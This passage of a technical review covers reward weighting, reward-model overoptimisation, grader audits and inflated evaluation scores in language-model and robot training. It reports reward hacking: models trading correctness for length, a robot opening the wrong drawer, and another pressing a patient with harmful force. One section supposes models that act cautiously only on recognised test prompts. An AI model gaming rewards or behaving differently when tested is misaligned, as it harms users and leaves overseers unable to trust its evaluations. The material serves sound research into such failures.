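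The calculation for noise also gives a rough estimate of how much a shared error can distort an evaluation. Suppose the reward is the sum of three independent, normally distributed terms: true quality (variance 1), an error the grader shares (variance 0.5) and an error it doesn't share (variance 0.5). When training raises the reward by 1 point, true quality rises by 0.5 and the shared error by 0.25. The grader's score therefore rises by 0.75, and a third of that gain comes from the shared error.

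Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance and had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

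Raising a component's weight under the same KL penalty makes training optimize it more strongly, so a weight revision can take a component past its peak even when the component itself hasn't changed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

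*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, which rises by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. Either way, more data raises the peak slowly, and a developer who replaces a reward component with one trained on few comparisons should optimize less strongly against it.

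Neither gold-model study used human judgements to measure quality. The gold model has errors, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. Aouad and colleagues also chose or reweighted existing answers without training a policy. The curves are good evidence that a proxy score can keep rising after quality has peaked, but the developer of a large deployed model can't use them to locate that model's peak.

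### Several rewards at once

When the reward is a weighted sum, each component can have its own peak, and the peaks may depend on one another. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small language model that had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, compared the reply's wording with that of a reference reply. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

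Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality by averaging several other metrics of vocabulary and variety that they had kept out of training. They first trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, over five random seeds. For both rewards, measured quality rose and then fell as the reward increased. They call the turning point that reward's proxy point.

Next they plotted quality against both rewards and fitted a surface to the results. The surface peaked at a different point from the pair of proxy points they had found for each reward separately. They attribute this difference to the correlation between the rewards, because optimizing one also changes the other. A developer who tunes each reward alone and then adds them together may therefore stop at the wrong values for both.

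The evidence for this is fairly thin. No single run reached the highest point on the surface, and the experiment compared only one pair of rewards, so the correlation didn't vary. The experiment also measured quality as an average of text statistics rather than with human ratings. But the practical problem doesn't depend on the exact location of the peak. If components stop being useful at different times, the best weights depend on how long training lasts.

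Moskovitz and colleagues propose adjusting the weights during training so that each component reaches its proxy point without exceeding it. Finding those points requires using the quality measure repeatedly, so it is no longer an independent check.

Recent work gives further reasons not to predict behaviour from the weights. *GDPO* (2026), which introduced the normalisation method described earlier, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly within a length limit. The model often sacrificed correctness to improve on length, the easier objective. Reducing the weight on length did not reliably restore correctness as the priority. Giving the length reward only to correct answers helped more.

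In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), changing the reward weights affected when an auxiliary reward came to dominate training, but not the final outcome. Testing early in training could therefore make new weights look successful when they had only delayed the problem. Developers should compare models trained with the old and new weights at several points in training.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, described earlier, suggests that its Qwen model didn't always follow the weights because simpler outputs seem to have been easier to learn, which mattered more than the weights.

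### A well-aligned reward with too much weight

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a case where checking before training that a reward pointed the right way was not enough to rule out overoptimisation.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A dense reward also gives credit for individual steps. The researchers estimated each step's value by having the model finish the solution several times from that point, and a step earned credit if it made a correct final answer more likely.

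To check the direction, they compared the dense reward's update with an independent estimate of the update that would most increase accuracy, using only the part that could not come from reweighting whole solutions. The cosine was 0.84, where 1 means the two updates point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. With the dense reward's step credits shuffled, it was about 0.

They then added the dense reward to the ordinary one at different weights and trained for 32 updates. At weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, accuracy was within 3 points of the accuracy from training on final answers alone. At a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower. In the high-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, yet alignment at the saved checkpoints stayed between 0.97 and 1.00.

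Answer length could not explain the loss, because it stayed within 1% of the length in the low-weight runs. However, the model's choice of words became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times as large. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with overoptimisation but don't claim to have proved it. Even if a reward component points in a good direction, a larger weight may not be safe, so the developer has to test the weight itself.

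In the same study, the program that checked answers looked for a final answer in a box but also accepted the last number in an unboxed solution. As a side effect of this lenient rule, models gradually stopped boxing their answers. Their scores didn't fall, but a stricter frozen test would have shown an apparent loss of mathematical ability, even though the main change was in format. Training with a strict checker prevented the drift without lowering accuracy.

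These were small models, and 5 is a large weight for a supplementary reward, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how much a deployed assistant would lose. A program can also check whether a mathematical answer is right, but most uses of an assistant have no such check.

### Success that hides a new failure

Simulated robots offer a similar advantage, since the simulator records what actually happened. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this record to study Robometer, a frozen reward model that scores a robot's work from camera images and an instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Luo and colleagues ran every policy on the same 512 random seeds, before and after training, and the simulator classified each attempt as a success, a wrong-drawer failure or some other failure.

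The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points for the first two measures:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer | Robometer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +0.137 |
| The simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 | +0.062 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would see a real improvement but miss the side effect. Using Robometer as the frozen grader would be a worse mistake, because its score rose more than twice as much as the other policy's for the policy trained with Robometer, which opened the wrong drawer far more often and succeeded no more often.

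Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check, with an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But most failures in the test were easy to recognise because the attempts achieved very little. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the AUC was 0.54.

The condition that predicts sycophancy also explains this result. Wrong-drawer attempts earned an average reward of 0.61, just below the 0.64 for successes but well above the 0.32 for all attempts. Training therefore replaced unproductive attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. This did not require Robometer to score wrong-drawer attempts above successes.

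Because the condition uses only the starting policy's behaviour, Luo and colleagues turned it into a check to run before training. They score the starting policy's attempts with the proposed reward and flag the reward if a known kind of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Its predictions held in all nine studies, including seven in which the researchers made the prediction before training.

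In one of those tests, the robot had to stack a red cube while a similar decoy stood nearby. Luo and colleagues predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

A developer planning a weight revision can use this method by scoring the current model's saved answers with the new weights, labelling the kinds of bad answer it already knows about, and checking which ones now earn an above-average reward. In the invented example of sycophancy, this would have exposed the combined change before any training.

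The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Over 120 trials for each reward, the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record, a difference with a margin of error of about 10 points. Luo and colleagues then repaired the reward by using the simulator to reset every object the instruction didn't name and having Robometer score the new images. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

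The controls make this strong evidence that the reward caused the failures, but it comes from two simulated tasks, only one of which was also tested on hardware. The researchers knew in advance which failure to look for, and the simulator could label it. For a chat assistant, nobody has a complete list of failures or a record of what a good answer would have been.

### Graders that seem to get worse as the model improves

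A weight revision can also distort the developer's checks on its graders. Many developers test a grader on the model's latest outputs to see whether it still separates good answers from bad ones. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that the test result can fall towards chance because the model has improved.

In one of their experiments, a language model solved grade-school mathematics problems. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and had its result in a box, and one grader scored the box format. The model then went through further training:

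| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful answers | 30% | 65% |
| Answers in the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Failures that had the right format | 16% | 96% |
| Format grader's AUC against overall success | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The grader still detected 99.5% of the unboxed answers, but it looks as if it stopped working because very few of them were left. Nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format grader cannot distinguish from successes.

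If q is the share of failures that have the right format, even a perfect format grader has an AUC of 1 − q/2. That is 0.92 when q is 16% and 0.52 when q is 96%. The check uses the same formula before and after the revision, but the revised model's answers have changed what it measures.

A developer who trusts the falling figure might replace a good grader or retrain it on recent outputs, which contain almost no format failures to learn from. In a further experiment on ECG data, this kind of retraining made a grader worse at recognising violations in another model's outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each grader on the kind of failure it is supposed to detect, and keeping examples of that failure in its training data. A developer can do this by saving bad answers from early checkpoints, before training makes them rare.

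### Models that recognise tests

Training can teach a model to behave differently on test items than on other prompts of the same kind. Suppose test prompts have a recognisable style, and the prompts used to reward caution share it. The model might learn to be cautious only when a prompt has that style and remain careless elsewhere. Raising the weight on caution would then make the model more cautious mostly in tests.

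If such a model scored 0.90 for caution on prompts it recognised and 0.50 on others, and it recognised 80% of the test items, its test score would be 0.82. In ordinary use, where it recognised no prompts, it would score 0.50. The frozen standard would measure the model's behaviour on the test accurately but overstate its caution with users by 0.32.

This could happen without any intention to deceive, because the model only has to learn to give different answers to different prompts. A more capable model might deliberately produce whatever earns a high score. Gao and colleagues call this adversarial Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They did not expect their experiments to capture it, because their models were too weak. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could do it.

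Solving this problem requires changing the prompts, because an independent grader would score the same unrepresentative answers. The developer can rewrite test items to look like ordinary requests, mix them with real ones, and compare the scores with those on the original items. If the gap between the two sets of scores widens after a weight revision, the model's behaviour on the original test has become a poorer guide to its behaviour in use.

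## Choosing reward weights by their evaluation results

A test can shape a model without being part of its reward. Suppose a developer trains twenty models with different reward weights, scores them all on a caution test, and keeps the weights that produced the best score. No model was rewarded for its test answers, but the developer has still selected weights that happened to suit the test. The test is then no longer held out, because a held-out test must play no part in choosing training settings.

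Some methods automate this process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots, the robots train on them, and the results guide the next attempt. In one round, a system called Eureka wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button. The best one led to an 89% success rate and the worst to 0%. Eureka then revised the best one.

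In *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Weng and Tan (2023) fit the reward to the performance metric itself. They also repeatedly train several copies of the agent and keep the one that scores best on the metric. This makes sense if the metric is the goal, as in the optimal reward problem described earlier, but the metric then can't be an independent check on the finished agent.

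### How much the winner is overrated

Every test score depends partly on luck, because a model may happen to do well on the items in that test. A developer who picks the model with the highest score is therefore partly selecting for luck.

Suppose the twenty weight settings produce models of exactly equal quality, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore looks about 2.8 points better than it is (1.87 × 1.5). The inflation grows with the number of settings, but slowly:

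| Settings tried | Inflation in standard errors | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.9 |

An ordinary significance test doesn't account for choosing the best of several settings. One setting has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true value, but the chance that at least one of twenty does so is 37%. The developer therefore needs to record how many settings it tried, including the ones it abandoned.

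The inflation is smaller if all the models answer the same items, because some of the chance error is then common to all their scores. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score is inflated by 2.0 points instead of 2.8.

Weight settings usually do differ in quality, so choosing by score helps. If true quality varies between settings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the errors are again independent, the winner leads the average by about 4.0 points on the test. Half of that lead reflects better quality, so the developer has found a better model but will overestimate the improvement by a factor of two.

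### What a fresh test removes

The developer can remove this inflation by scoring the winner on new items. Luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second, so if the twenty models are equally good, the winner's lead disappears on average. The old model has to answer the new items too. If the developer instead runs all twenty models on the new items and picks the best again, the inflation returns.

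New items don't remove errors that both tests share. Suppose the grader overrates a confident tone, and differences in tone alone spread the twenty models' scores by 1 point. The winner now leads by 3.4 points on the first test and still leads by 1.0 on new items with the same grader, although all the models are equally good.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* contains an example of each kind of error. Its researchers tried 24 configurations of a reward-design method on four robot tasks and stopped when one beat the original method by 0.21 in benchmark score. Some of that lead could have been luck. They then compared that configuration with other methods on 21 tasks. The ranking held when they excluded all the tasks they had used during development, including the original four, so luck on those tasks can't explain the ranking.

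However, the benchmark's own errors remained. On two tasks that required a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of those nine and judged all of them unnatural. That is a small panel drawn from the project itself, but the researchers also had evidence that didn't depend on the raters' judgment. They wrote two simple programs that earned comparable rewards by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. More tests with the same reference reward would have confirmed the high scores without revealing the problem.

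### Using the same holdout again

A test is no longer fresh once the developer acts on its results. The slow growth of inflation in the table applies when the developer chooses all the settings in advance. Inflation can grow much faster when the developer uses each result to decide what to try next.

For example, suppose a developer makes twenty small changes to the weights, one after another, and keeps each change that raises the test score. None of them affects true quality, but each moves the score up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The developer keeps about ten changes, which each add 0.4 points on average (0.8 standard deviations). If the effects add up, the score rises by about 4 points. Trying the same twenty changes separately and keeping only the best would have inflated the score by about 0.9 points.

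Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Only a program can access the holdout data. When an analyst asks a question, the program computes the answer on both the development data and the holdout. If the two answers are close, it returns the development answer, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new holdout.

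The noise makes it hard to overfit the holdout, so the analyst can safely ask many more questions. It also hides small improvements, a serious drawback for a developer whose weight revisions typically change scores by a point or less. The method protects only against luck in the choice of items, so it would not correct a grader's bias.

### Rewards that suit only one learning setup

A developer can also overfit reward weights to the training setup. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of tuning rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) later studied those consequences in a version of the grid with the hungry and thirsty agent, again using the number of steps without hunger as the fixed measure.

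Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and changed the discount factor for later rewards. With one reward function, agents averaged about 94,300 steps without hunger over training when the factor was 0.8, and about 12,600 when it was 0.99. The rankings of all the reward functions under the two factors were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each average in the rankings came from only ten agents, but 1,000 further runs confirmed the largest differences.

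They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The ten whose agents did best on the fixed measure would receive a bonus. On average, participants tried 4.1 reward functions.

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice was valid at least in the easier layouts of the grid. They tested all of these participants' reward functions with three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had rejected a reward function that did much better than their final choice under at least one algorithm. One participant tried a reward function that produced 138,092 steps without hunger with one of the algorithms, but submitted one that produced 1,031.

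This criterion makes overfitting fairly easy to find, because only one rejected reward function has to do better than the chosen one under any of the three algorithms. The participants may also have chosen well for their own algorithm. But a developer who tunes weights on a small model and then trains a large one with different settings needs weights that work for both.

Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. For one of these functions, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes mainly to people rating how good each state is and forgetting that the agent adds up its rewards over time. The layout also changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, so participants who trained only a few agents saw few of the twelve layouts. The study covers one small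 task, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Developers have several ways to limit the influence of evaluation results on the final score:

| Safeguard | Problem that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and final tests | Errors that both tests share | Fewer items for choosing weights |
| Weights fixed before any comparison | The weights may be poor | No gains from tuning |
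| Different graders for training and evaluation | Mistakes that both graders make | A second grader, and labels to check it |
| Criteria kept out of the reward | The developer may still choose weights by them | No direct training on those criteria |
| Tests held by another team or an outside body | The reported results still guide the developer | Delay, and less detail about failures |

In the earlier example with real differences between settings, choosing by the whole test gained 2.0 points of true quality. Reserving half the items for a final test gives the developer an estimate it can trust, but raises the standard error of the development test to 2.1 and lowers the expected gain by 0.4 points, to 1.6.

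In *GRACE-DS*, Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that build prediction models from tables of data. They scored each attempt with weights of 0.55 for performance, 0.15 for planning and 0.30 for code and process quality. They set these weights before comparing different ways of running the agents and never adjusted them to improve the results. The agents did not train on this reward, so the study tests the procedure for choosing weights but not its effect on a trained model.

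Fixing weights in advance doesn't show that they are good, so Tsymbalov and colleagues also ran one of the models under 15 different sets of weights, with 120 attempts for each. Average quality on the hidden test was 0.521 with the original weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 with the others. The original weights didn't score highest, as they probably would have if the researchers had picked them for the best result.

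Swapping the weights for performance and code changed quality by 0.005, but the 95% interval runs from −0.039 to 0.049, so the check can't rule out modest effects. Repeating the check for a trained model would require a separate training run for each set of weights, which few developers could afford for a large model.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) used different graders for training and evaluation. Qwen3-8B graded answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B graded the finished models. They trained two small language models on rubrics in which some criteria depend on others. For example, an answer should get less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Their method reduces credit in such cases, and they compared it with an ordinary weighted sum.

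These are different models, but they belong to the same family and may make the same mistakes. Lv and colleagues therefore graded the finished models again with the graders recommended for each benchmark, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini. These are the gains over the weighted sum, averaged over the two trained models:

| Benchmark | Graded by Qwen3-32B | Graded by the benchmark's own grader |
|---|---|---|
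| HealthBench | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| WritingBench | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| PLawBench (legal reasoning) | 7.1 | 6.3 |

All three gains shrank, by about a tenth on average. Mistakes shared by the Qwen models could explain the drop, but so could a difference in scale, since a point from one grader may not equal a point from another. Most of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on Qwen's judgement. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people also preferred the new method's answer in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. But they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, so all these checks could have missed an error in the rubric itself.

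A developer can measure how independent two graders are by having both grade pairs of answers that already have trusted labels. If each grader picks the wrong answer in 20% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 4% of pairs, and the second grader will catch 80% of the first one's mistakes. If both are wrong in 12% of pairs, the second will catch only 40%. The pairs should include answers from the newly trained model, because training tends to produce the kinds of answers that the first grader overrates.

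**Separating the answer reader.** The program that reads a model's final answer also needs checking. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often uses the same function to find the answer, assign the reward and report accuracy. In one small experiment on school mathematics, this function accepted only answers inside special tags. Training raised the reported accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10% to 27%, while the share of answers with tags rose from 42% to 89%.

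The share of tagged answers that were correct rose only from 24% to 30%. If that share had stayed at 24%, the extra tags alone would have raised reported accuracy to 21%, so about two thirds of the gain came from formatting. A separate LLM judge, which could read answers in any format, marked the untrained model correct on 23 of 50 problems and the trained model correct on 24.

The experiment also trained models using two other rules for extracting the answer. Taking the last number in the response matched the model's intended answer most often, but the model trained with this rule solved only 16 of the 50 problems according to the judge. The experiment used one random seed, 100 training problems and a very small model, so it can't establish which rule is best for training. The gain from formatting is more likely to recur in other experiments, because it results directly from not accepting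 untagged answers.

**Keeping some criteria out of the reward.** In one task from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One trained policy scored well on the task's reference reward but badly on a separate score for patients' preferences. At one point, the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

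The drawback is that a robot with no reward for gentleness may never learn it. If the developer keeps trying weights until the preference score looks acceptable, the developer is selecting weights by that score too. A developer could reward the robot for staying below a force limit and keep patients' ratings for the final evaluation.

A separate team or an outside body can run the test and hide its items and detailed results from the people who choose the weights. GRACE-DS does this in software. An agent can ask for a score on validation data whose labels it can't see, and the program then scores the agent's best candidate once on a hidden test. Agents using the most successful procedure validated an average of 5.4 candidates per attempt, and Tsymbalov and colleagues found no sign that these agents had overfitted to the validation scores.

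The separation works less well if the evaluator reports every result to the developer. Reporting only pass or fail reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. If the pass mark for the twenty equally good models equals their true quality, about half will pass, and their scores will be 1.2 points too high on average, compared with 2.8 for the highest-scoring model. An outside evaluator may also use a grader with the same biases as the developer's.

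### Letting evaluation improve training

Evaluation can improve training only if developers use the results. In the same example, a developer who ignored the scores and chose at random would forgo the 2.0 points. The inflated score is a problem only if the developer treats it as accurate.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives some support for using the evaluation measure directly. Its two best methods differed only in how they chose between rewards. The one that used the benchmark's reference reward ranked first across the 21 tasks, and the one that used a vision model's rating of how well the robot had completed the task ranked second. But the ranking used benchmark scores, which favours a method that had access to the benchmark's reward, so it doesn't show which method's robots behaved more as people wanted.

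A final test is also of little use if the developer won't act on a bad result. If the developer in the running example learns of the loss of caution only from the final test, it should still change the weights, even though the test items will no longer be fresh. It can move those items to the development set and write new ones for the next final test.

New test items can be expensive, especially when experts have to write or grade them. A developer who can't afford them should report how many settings it compared, how many times it used the final test, and the standard error of the scores. Readers can then estimate how much of the reported gain could be luck.
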